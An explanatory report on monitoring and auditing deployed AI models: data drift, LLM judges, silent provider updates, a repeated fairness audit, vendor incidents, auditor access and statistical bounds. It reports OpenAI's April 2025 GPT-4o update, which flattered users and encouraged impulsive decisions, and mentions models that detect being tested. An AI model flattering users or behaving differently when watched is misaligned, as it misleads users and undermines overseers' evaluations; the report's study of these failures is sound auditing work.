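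AEGIS raises a separate alarm about the model already in use if that model performs too poorly on the newest batch or if the drift score exceeds 0.90. It can therefore approve a new model and raise an alarm about the old one at the same time. Drift scores between 0.70 and 0.90 trigger neither conditional approval nor the alarm. Afdideh and colleagues call this a deliberate buffer, but it means that a batch with 80 percent of its features shifted could get a milder response than one with half shifted.

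The sepsis experiment used public intensive-care data and a conventional model. For the initial model and five rounds of retraining on real patients from one hospital, the drift score was zero and AEGIS approved every model. Afdideh and colleagues then constructed five scenarios to exercise the rules:

| Round | New batch | Drift score | Sensitivity on Golden set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
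| 6 | Half the patients from a second hospital | 0.412 | 0.809 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Clean data from the first hospital | 0.000 | 0.702 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with severely distorted measurements | 1.000 | 0.697 | Approval and alarm |
| 9 | Clean data from the first hospital | 0.029 | 0.824 | Approval |
| 10 | 25,000 patients with corrupted measurements and diagnoses | 1.000 | 0.428 | Rejection and alarm |

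These outcomes show that the software can produce each decision but not, as Afdideh and colleagues stress, that it would detect unplanned problems. Round 7 is still informative because sensitivity fell while the drift score was zero. Adding data from the second hospital's patients to the training set a round earlier had changed the model, and only the labelled Golden set revealed the effect.

AEGIS's approval of the round 8 candidate does not fit the published rules. The candidate's sensitivity was lower than that of the candidate sent to clinical review a round earlier, and 0.026 below that of the first approved model. The paper acknowledges that the floor and reference rules alone would have sent it to review. It attributes the approval to a "gold-standard deferral" connected with the alarm, but the listed rules do not include this deferral.

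In a separate experiment, Afdideh and colleagues tested detection on real data without constructed changes. They drew batches from both hospitals and compared each batch with a reference sample from the first hospital. In the table, ROC-AUC (AUC for short) measures how well the drift score separates the two hospitals' batches.

| Patients per batch | ROC-AUC | Average drift score, second hospital | Share of second-hospital batches above 0.30 |
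|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.039 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.083 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.153 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.266 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.396 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.538 | 100% |

In batches of 100 patients, the score separated the two hospitals perfectly but never reached the preset threshold of 0.30. That threshold caught every batch from the second hospital only when batches had at least 500 patients. The difference between the hospitals was the same at every batch size, so a fixed threshold on this score partly measures batch size. A small hospital that adopted 0.30 and checked 100 patients at a time would get no warning. No batch from the first hospital crossed the threshold, though zero in 100 batches is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent. Scores from the second hospital did not reach 0.90, the threshold for the drift alarm, so a move to a different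 hospital would not have set it off.

The drift score covers only covariate shift. Afdideh and colleagues leave direct detection of concept drift to future work. Performance checks might reveal it indirectly, but they depend on expert labels, which AEGIS assumes are available and reliable.

The second demonstration of AEGIS, on outlining brain tumours in scans, shows another difficulty. The Golden set contained scans of treated patients, while later training batches contained scans taken before surgery. AEGIS rejected the last five models because they scored below the last approved model's 0.742 on the Golden set. One of them scored 0.707 there but 0.931 on the incoming scans, the best result in the experiment. Rejecting it may be right for a clinic that mostly sees treated patients but wrong for one that mostly sees patients who have not yet had surgery. The margin was also narrow, and a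 tolerance of 0.019 would have approved all five models.

### Why language models are harder to monitor

The sepsis predictor takes a fixed list of measurements and returns one number, which can be checked against a later diagnosis. Drift is harder to detect in a language model that drafts clinical notes, because both its input and its output are free text. Rao and colleagues list drift detection among the unsolved problems of monitoring. Varying outputs add to the problem, because two answers to the same request may differ by chance alone.

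Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that general language models also lack the usual starting point for monitoring, a defined task and population. Developers train a sepsis model on a defined population, so there is reason to expect it to perform worse on a different one. A general language model was not trained for any one clinical task or population, and its behaviour will vary across populations in ways that are hard to predict. They recommend monitoring shared abilities, such as summarising, across all the tasks that use them. If a model occasionally omits information from discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions, it may be possible to see that it fails on very long records only by combining the errors from all three.

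The hospital must still decide what to measure in the text. A narrow measure, such as how often notes mention medication, detects little beyond the change it was designed for, while a broad measure of similarity detects many changes, but slowly. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) present a monitor that learns what to look for instead of relying on a measure fixed in advance. It uses past text to estimate what has changed, bets on that estimate before the next item arrives, and then revises it. They tested the monitor on rheumatology notes drafted by an AI scribe, software that writes up medical visits, at a San Francisco hospital system in the 60 days before and after a known model update. It detected the change substantially faster than monitors with fixed measures.

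The scribe's notes had become more concise and better organised, and many of the rheumatologists considered them improved, so the monitor had correctly detected a change for the better. Someone has to grade the text to find out whether a change is harmful, and there is no single correct note to compare it with, because two doctors could write different but acceptable summaries of the same visit.

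Human grading is slow, so many organisations use an "LLM judge", a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. The judge can also drift. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can stop agreeing with human graders when the cases or an organisation's policies change. The supplier may also update the judge. If scores then fall, the product may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter, and the scores alone don't show which.

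*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix checks its LLM judges against human raters. Each week, the judges assessed hundreds of thousands of short explanations of why a viewer might like a title, and human raters graded about 300. A decline in agreement between the judges and the raters triggered a change to the judge's instructions, subject to human review. Such a small sample is slow to show changes in how well a judge catches rare errors. If the sample were random and 5 percent of explanations were bad, it would contain about 15 bad ones a week. Confirming that the share of bad explanations the judge catches had fallen from 80 to 75 percent would then take about 35 weeks.

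To distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the product, Li uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have already graded. The current judge regularly regrades these items. Because the items and the human grades stay the same, the gap between the judge's grades and the human grades can change only if the judge does. With 200 anchor items and one regrading for every five new items, the method detected a real change of judge model in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchor items and one regrading for every 20 new items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

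In a further test, Li instructed the judge to grade more strictly, which made an unchanged product appear to decline. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset, but it had to wait for 300 items after each product alarm so that enough anchor evidence could accumulate. An organisation that acted on the first alarm would more often have withdrawn a working product.

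Monitoring against an anchor set can miss errors when the set's human grades are out of date. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) raises the risk that a judge will keep applying an old standard after clinical guidelines change. The human grades would reflect the same old standard, so the gap between them and the judge's grades would stay constant, and the monitor would raise no alarm until experts regraded the anchor items.

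## What do providers change after release, and do earlier audits still hold?

The hospital in the earlier examples had its own copy of the sepsis predictor, so it kept using version 1.0 until somebody installed version 1.1. Most organisations that build on a language model have no copy of it. They send each request to the provider's servers through an application programming interface (API), naming the model they want, and the provider decides what runs under that name. An employer that commissions a bias audit of its hiring tool in March and changes nothing may therefore be using a different system by June.

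### Three layers of change

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort these changes into three layers.

A provider can change the model itself after release by training it further, replacing it with a smaller model that imitates it, or storing its parameters (also called weights) at lower numerical precision. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run but can alter its answers. Precision can also differ between companies that host the same model. Together AI, a hosting company, discloses that it runs gpt-oss-120b in a format called MXFP4, while its competitor Groq does not disclose the precision at which it runs the same weights.

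The system layer is the rest of the AI system, including the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), filters, document retrieval, tools, and the routing that decides which model or server handles a request. Suppose a provider tightens a filter on medical information, which causes a hiring tool to stop returning scores for résumés that mention a disability. The weights have not changed, but the tool now treats disabled applicants differently.

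The surface layer covers differences between products with the same model name. A chatbot and an API can differ in version, system prompt or filters. When Abraham and Bucknall compiled their Silent Updates Scorecard, none of the seven companies offering both disclosed which version its chatbot was running. Microsoft's Azure service adds a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks. Tests of a chatbot are therefore weak evidence about a hiring tool built on the API.

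Customers can avoid some of these changes by requesting a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model. Many model names are aliases, which the provider points to newer versions over time. DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, kept the name "deepseek-chat" available for 19 months and pointed it to ten documented releases in that time. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a silent update if it materially affects behaviour and the provider does not disclose it with a named version and a date. DeepSeek listed its versions in release notes, so its changes were not silent by this definition, but a customer who relied on the name alone would have missed them.

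### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In the best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. In the first version of the paper, they asked each snapshot whether 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 percent. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without edits and passed the tests fell from 52 to 10 percent.

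Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less able. A reply that July, AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that a model's capability (what it can do) is different from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). All 500 numbers in the prime-number test were prime. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". In most cases, neither version checked for divisors. In the programming test, the June version had put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted any answer with extra text as a failure.

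The revised paper supports much of this criticism. When Chen and colleagues removed the formatting, the June version solved 70 percent of the programming problems, up from 52 percent in March. But on a mix of primes and composites, GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, whereas the critics had found all the versions about equally poor. The critics had left out composites with factors below 30, which are the easiest to recognise, and this may explain the disagreement.

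The distinction between capability and behaviour matters less for an audit than it did in that debate, because audits usually report behaviour. GPT-4 directly answered 21 percent of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5 percent in June. A March safety audit would have given the wrong figure for June, regardless of what the model could still do. AI as Normal Technology also accepted that a change in behaviour can break a product as thoroughly as a loss of capability.

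Chen and colleagues also measured how much the answers varied by chance. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, 27 percent of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. Two runs of the same snapshot differed on only 2.8 percent of questions for March and 7.0 percent for June. Overall scores can hide such changes. GPT-4's score on a US medical licensing exam fell by about four percentage points, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed, as the June version corrected some old errors and made new ones.

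These studies compared two snapshots that OpenAI offered side by side. A customer could have avoided the changes by requesting the March snapshot by name, but only for the few months that OpenAI then maintained each snapshot. *ChatLog* (2023) instead followed ChatGPT from month to month and found that its results changed in steps. For example, ChatGPT's score on a reading-comprehension test dropped from 58 in March to 48 in April, and the next notable changes came between June and July. More recently, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

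### A fairness audit repeated after a year

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested what happens to an audit that somebody has already relied on, which none of the work above examined. The study repeated one fairness audit over 13 months, with 248,400 requests to models from five providers.

The audit simulated a venture capital fund. Each request gave a language model a short start-up pitch with the founder's name and university, and asked whether to invest and how many euros. The founders were invented, and their 36 names signalled gender and one of six origins (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma). Half of the profiles named Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest named the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. One run of one model on one pitch repeated each combination of name and university 25 times,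 for a total of 5,400 requests.

Facchini ran four models in September 2025, six in September 2026, and six again in October 2026, this time on six different pitches. The main measure was the "elite premium", the extra money the models gave founders from the three prestigious universities. Facchini expresses it as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Facchini chose the premium because it was large and common enough to track, and takes no position on whether it is unfair, since an investor might have economic reasons for it.

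By September 2026, only one of the four original models could be audited again in the same way. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service Facchini had used.

**Study 1** examined the remaining model, a dated snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model's elite premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37, or from about €17,000 to €13,000 per founder. Its preference for French over White American names, which was 0.30 in 2025, disappeared. The penalty for attending a Chinese university instead of an American one shrank by 60 percent, and the penalty for attending a British one shrank by 79 percent. When Facchini repeated the audit five weeks later, the elite premium was 0.38, which suggests the fall over the year was more than ordinary variation between runs.

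In a joint test of all nine effects that Facchini tracked, the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). The individual changes are less certain. The falls in the elite and French premiums are statistically significant if every request counts as independent evidence. If the 36 names are instead treated as a sample of all the names the study could have used, neither fall is significant after correction for testing nine effects. A further test ruled out a change in the elite premium as large as 0.2. A fund could therefore still have relied on a 2025 audit's finding that GPT-4.1 favoured elite graduates, but not on the exact size of the premium it measured.

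**Study 2** compared each original model with the successor that its provider offered in September 2026:

| Provider | Elite premium (d), original | Elite premium (d), successor | Gap in euros, original | Gap in euros, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.37 | 0.34 | 12,966 | 24,987 |
| Google | 0.42 | 0.41 | 32,141 | 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.77 | 31,421 | 75,055 |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.51 | 24,084 | 19,691 |

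Every model favoured elite graduates, but whether a new model was more biased than its predecessor can depend on the measure. Mistral's gap in euros fell, but its standardised gap (d) more than doubled because the new model's investments varied much less overall. OpenAI's gap in euros nearly doubled, while its d barely changed.

The overall pattern of effects differed between original and successor in all four pairs. For the elite gap alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after correction for all 36 comparisons. Facchini measured both OpenAI models on the same day. In the other three pairs, he measured the original in 2025 and the successor in 2026, so those comparisons mix the effect of changing the model with that of a year passing.

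DeepSeek's bias also changed form. The old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. The new model funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who kept measuring only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported that the bias had shrunk by two-thirds.

The October repeats show how uncertain a single run can be. Of the five models Facchini reran under an unchanged name, three showed no change that survived correction. Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, saw its premium rise from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks. The premium for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol halved from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had already varied between 0.27 and 0.42 within the September run. With only one repeat per model, Facchini could not establish whether Claude had changed or just varies from run to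 run. Some audits that appear out of date may therefore have been less precise from the start than their margins of error implied.

Study 3 tested whether the premium depended on the business in the pitch. Six models each judged six start-ups, in fields from logistics to physiotherapy. The premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and start-up, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Its size was much less stable, and for each of the other five models, the largest premium was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the smallest. Every model judged the pitches in the same order, so the study cannot separate the effect of the pitch from any change during the run. Still, the premium measured in an audit of one pitch would be a poor guide to the premium for another.

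### Version drift, product drift and evidence that expires

Facchini distinguishes two ways in which a provider can make an audit out of date. In version drift, the model behind a name stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example with new infrastructure, filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. On 8 October 2026, for instance, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the change in its changelog, but nothing in the responses indicated it.

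Facchini builds a theory of "evidence anchoring" from these ideas. A whole class of models can share a bias, perhaps because their makers train them on similar data, so the bias can survive each replacement. But the audit evidence describes one model on one date, and it expires when the provider changes that model. Facchini therefore suggests either auditing a provider's successive models as a class or requiring providers to keep versions stable and identify the version in every response.

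There is strong evidence that the elite premium persists, since it was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch. But Facchini selected that bias partly because it was present across models. Other biases may be less durable, as GPT-4.1's preference for French names seems to have vanished within a year. Evidence that biases persist also doesn't help an organisation whose audit found none, because the next version could introduce one.

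The study has other limits, most of which Facchini states openly:

- The software did not record which model identifier came back with the 2025 responses. Billing records support the identity of three of the models but not of GPT-4.1, on which Study 1 depends. There the evidence is the code that sent the requests.
- The prompts were identical in both years, which rules them out as a cause. But outputs alone cannot reveal whether OpenAI changed how it ran GPT-4.1 or substituted another model, so version drift is only an interpretation.
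- Facchini developed the theory after collecting the data for Studies 1 and 2. Those studies show that the data are consistent with the theory, but they are not an independent test of it. For Study 3, Facchini fixed the predicted direction beforehand.

### How much notice do providers give?

Facchini also reviewed 43 passages from the public documentation, policies and contracts of the five providers and Together AI, as they stood on 29 October 2026:

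| Company | Stated minimum notice before retiring a generally available model | What happened to the audited model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Still in service |
| Google | None | About 3.5 months' notice |
| Together AI (host of DeepSeek's model) | 2 to 3 weeks | Facchini found only a removal date |

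In both cases where Facchini could compare the stated notice period with the actual one, the company gave half the notice it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter periods for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case. The notice periods appear in documentation that the companies can edit at any time. None of the public contracts guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes to a specific model, though large customers may have negotiated better terms.

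Facchini stresses that no notice period covers a full year, which is how long New York City's hiring law lets employers rely on a bias audit. That comparison may be too strict. An employer needs time to audit the successor before the old model is retired, and three months could be enough if the employer acts on the announcement.

Version drift is the harder problem because providers may not announce it. According to OpenAI's documentation, its infrastructure settings change a few times a year and can alter a model's output. Anthropic promises that its fixed versions will stay the same, but the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. In July 2026 it redeployed its model Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. Anthropic published the date of that change, but Facchini found no document showing whether anything similar had happened to GPT-4.1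 between the two audits.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies' own accounts of failed changes show what their tests can miss even when they have full access to the system. The fullest account of a change to a model's training is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

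The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that guide a model's training. People sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the update went through four kinds of review:

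1. **Automated tests** of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally gave good results. None of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged it.
2. **Safety tests** that could block a release concentrated on harm by malicious users, so a model that was too agreeable to ordinary users could pass.
3. **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked the new version.
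4. **Expert testers** did not flag sycophancy explicitly, but some reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable numbers and released the update. The user trial was poorly suited to revealing the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that had probably helped cause it. A model that had learned to please its raters would probably do well in such a trial.

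By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, ChatGPT users had received the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and the old one again. An outside audit that week could have described any of these versions. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, to test for sycophancy and to announce even small updates.

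### Infrastructure faults in Claude in 2025

A service can also get worse when nobody intends to change the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, traces a month of complaints about Claude to three overlapping faults in the systems that run it:

- **Routing.** From 5 August, about 0.8 percent of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how the company balanced its traffic on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had persistently poor results.
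- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a configuration error occasionally made very unlikely words probable. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- **Numerical precision.** A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word fragment and then choosing among the likely ones. Some of Anthropic's chips did parts of this calculation in 16-bit and parts in 32-bit arithmetic, and the mismatch sometimes eliminated the most probable option. A fix for that problem exposed a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable options. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

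Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try changes, and releases them to a small group first. The evaluations missed the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports looked like random variation.

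The routing fault would have been hard to find by testing. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of test questions correctly, and the fault reduces this to 40 percent on the requests it affects. With 0.8 percent of requests affected, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.3 percentage points, and a tester would need roughly 120,000 questions to detect the drop reliably. In the worst hour, accuracy would fall by 6.4 points and about 325 questions would be enough, but only if the tester ran them during that hour.

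The faults also differed by platform. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the routing fault never affected more than 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, and the output corruption did not occur. An auditor who tested Claude through Bedrock could have accurately reported that it was working well while customers of Anthropic's own API were getting corrupted answers. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and committing to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

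### Claude Code in 2026

The following spring, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, again found three causes, this time in the product built around the model, and the API was unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much the model reasons by default before answering, because long waits made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown a slight loss of quality, which it accepted in exchange for shorter waits, and it explained the change in a message inside the product. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.

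The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The bug passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing. It arose only in sessions that had been idle that long, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it.

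On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of the model's messages. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline in performance. A broader set of tests run during the investigation found a 3 percent drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction four days later.

InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had been using different builds of the program from its customers. The company has since said that more staff will use the exact public version. An outside user, Stella Laurenzo, had analysed 6,852 saved session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code towards editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in that analysis, but the symptoms closely match the faults it describes. Tests of the same models through the API would have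 missed all three faults.

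## What can an outside auditor establish about a deployed system?

Anthropic took weeks to trace the faults that degraded Claude in 2025, although it controlled the servers and employed the people who ran them. An outside auditor usually has much less access. A firm that an employer hires to examine a screening tool may get only a customer account and the vendor's documentation. What the firm can conclude depends on how much of the system it can inspect and how many cases it can test. Even a sound conclusion is of little use if customers receive a different model from the one the firm examined.

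### Three sources of opacity

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, gives three reasons why outsiders cannot understand systems such as spam filters and credit scores. The owner may keep the system secret, the people examining it may lack the technical knowledge, or the algorithm may be too complex for anyone to follow.

All three can apply to the sepsis predictor. The company may refuse to disclose the records it used for training. If it hands over its files, the hospital's compliance officer may be unable to read them. An engineer who can read every parameter may still be unable to explain why one patient scored higher than another, because the score combines many small calculations.

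A contract or court order can overcome secrecy, and an auditor who lacks skills can hire specialists, but neither makes a complex model simple. Even a skilled auditor with every file must therefore rely largely on testing, supplemented by research methods that partly explain a model's internal calculations. A law that only requires disclosure will achieve little if nobody who receives the files can analyse them.

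### What each kind of access allows

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input the auditor sends | Showing that particular failures happen, and estimating how often |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Better-guided searches for failures |
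| White-box | The parameters and internal calculations, and the ability to train the model further | Much stronger searches, tests for suppressed abilities, partial explanations |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | Tracing problems to their causes and judging the company's decisions |

Black-box access is enough for some important findings. The Michigan researchers who tested the first Epic Sepsis Model needed only its scores and the hospital's records to find that it missed most septic patients. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because it provides direct evidence of how the system behaves in practice. The 2025 faults in Claude support this view, because they arose in the systems that ran the model, and an auditor with only a copy of the model's weights would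 have missed them.

An auditor with only black-box access cannot examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the auditor can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. This matters because a provider can change a filter without changing the model.

An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that cause failures. Casper and colleagues report that these searches are much more effective than unguided ones, especially for image models. The auditor can also train the model further on a few examples, which sometimes brings back harmful abilities that the developer's safety training had only suppressed.

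Access to internals might also help an auditor show that a model lacks a particular behavior. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor checking whether a model panders to users by adapting its answers to their politics. Black-box tests can only accumulate examples in which it does not. Showing that nothing in the model's internal calculations distinguished conservative users from liberal ones would be stronger evidence. But the methods for this are still imperfect, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, and an auditor may fail to find the distinction only because the tool was too weak.

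Documents and staff can reveal problems that testing the product would not. An auditor who could read the release records or interview OpenAI's expert testers would have learned of their doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update and known what to investigate. An auditor with only an API account could not have learned of those doubts. For these reasons, Casper and colleagues want audit reports to state what access the auditor had. Finding no problems after a week with a customer account is much weaker evidence of safety than finding none after a month with the weights and training records.

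### Providers' concerns and the proposed safeguards

Companies worry that giving auditors deeper access could leak their models or trade secrets. A leaked model could also harm the public, because whoever obtained it could remove its safeguards. In 2021, while lobbying the EU on the draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

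They propose three types of safeguard:

- **Technical.** The auditor sends analysis programs to the provider's servers, which run them on the model and return the results, so the weights never leave. The auditor could first develop the programs on a mock version of the model.
- **Physical.** The auditor works at the provider's premises in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.
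- **Legal.** Confidentiality agreements, terms of engagement and rules on conflicts of interest bind the auditor, as they do in financial auditing.

Casper and colleagues think these measures can reduce the risk of leaks to about that of common existing practices. They note that employees may be more likely than auditors to take knowledge to a competitor, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. The technical safeguard is the least developed, because some results that look harmless would allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights. Someone would also have to settle disputes about which analyses a provider may refuse. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues make a similar case in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) for deep but secure access to the companies developing the most advanced models.

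### How much does a clean test rule out?

Suppose an auditor sends n requests to a medical chatbot and finds no dangerous answer. If the true failure rate is p and the requests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

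The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. For a service that handles a million requests a day, it gives:

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

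These numbers are minimums. If the auditor sees a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes roughly 474,000 trials. If the graders recognise only 80 percent of dangerous answers, the auditor needs 375,000 trials even when they find no failures. At one minute per answer, a person would need about two and a half years of full-time work to read 300,000 answers. A language model could grade them much faster, but the auditor would then have to establish how many failures it misses.

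The trials must also be independent. An auditor who writes 3,000 questions and asks each one 100 times has 300,000 answers, but if failures depend mainly on the question, they count as closer to 3,000 independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate is closer to 1 in 1,000. The bound is also weaker for any subset of requests. If 1 percent of 300,000 independent trials concern children, the auditor has only 3,000 clean trials for children, which again gives a bound of about 1 in 1,000.

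The hardest condition to meet is probably that the test requests reflect realistic use. Casper and colleagues note that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The 3/n rule supplies one by assuming that the trials are a random sample of the requests the system will receive. The provider has records of past requests, but an outside auditor usually does not, so even this simple calculation may depend on access to the provider's data. If use later shifts, the bound may no longer hold.

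A bound on the average failure rate is also of little use for assessing deliberate misuse, because people who want a chatbot to help them make a weapon keep trying different requests until one works and then share it. A skilled search for failures is more informative about this risk than a large random sample, although it can't measure how often ordinary users will encounter the problem. Some models also detect when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they behave in use.

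### Is the served model the one that was tested?

All this assumes that the auditor tested the model that customers receive. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard examines whether the public can check this. It rates nine providers on 29 questions about their version names, changelogs, safety reports and terms of service. Scores averaged 16.4 out of 37 and ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The scorecard also rates seven hosts, companies that run other developers' models, on four additional questions.

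None of the nine providers gave outsiders a way to trace an API response to a published evaluation of the model that produced it. The providers test their models, and seven publish quantitative safety results, but those results usually refer to a product name rather than a specific snapshot. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while API customers request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not specify which dated version produced its figures.

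Anthropic came closest. It states in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, and customers can request that snapshot by name. However, some dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. Customers also have to take the provider's word that the model name in an API response is accurate. No public mechanism shows that the weights, instructions and filters in use match those in the evaluation.

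Six of the nine providers have terms that may restrict an auditor from benchmarking their systems independently. Cohere explicitly prohibits using its services for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products, which they could plausibly apply to benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall cite Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, with benchmarking reportedly among its concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an independent auditor. Still, an auditor cannot be sure in advance that a provider will allow benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

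One person assigned all the scores. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score independently, so differences of a point or two between providers mean little. The finding that no provider offers full traceability is more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples. The scores measure only public disclosure, and an auditor working under contract might obtain information that a provider does not publish.

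### Tests for a changed or substituted model

An auditor can also try to infer a model's identity from its outputs. Companies that host models can save money by substituting a smaller model or a lower-precision copy, and some resellers appear to do so. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they send the requests. It found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent correctly through the official API and about 37 percent through each of the three resellers tested.

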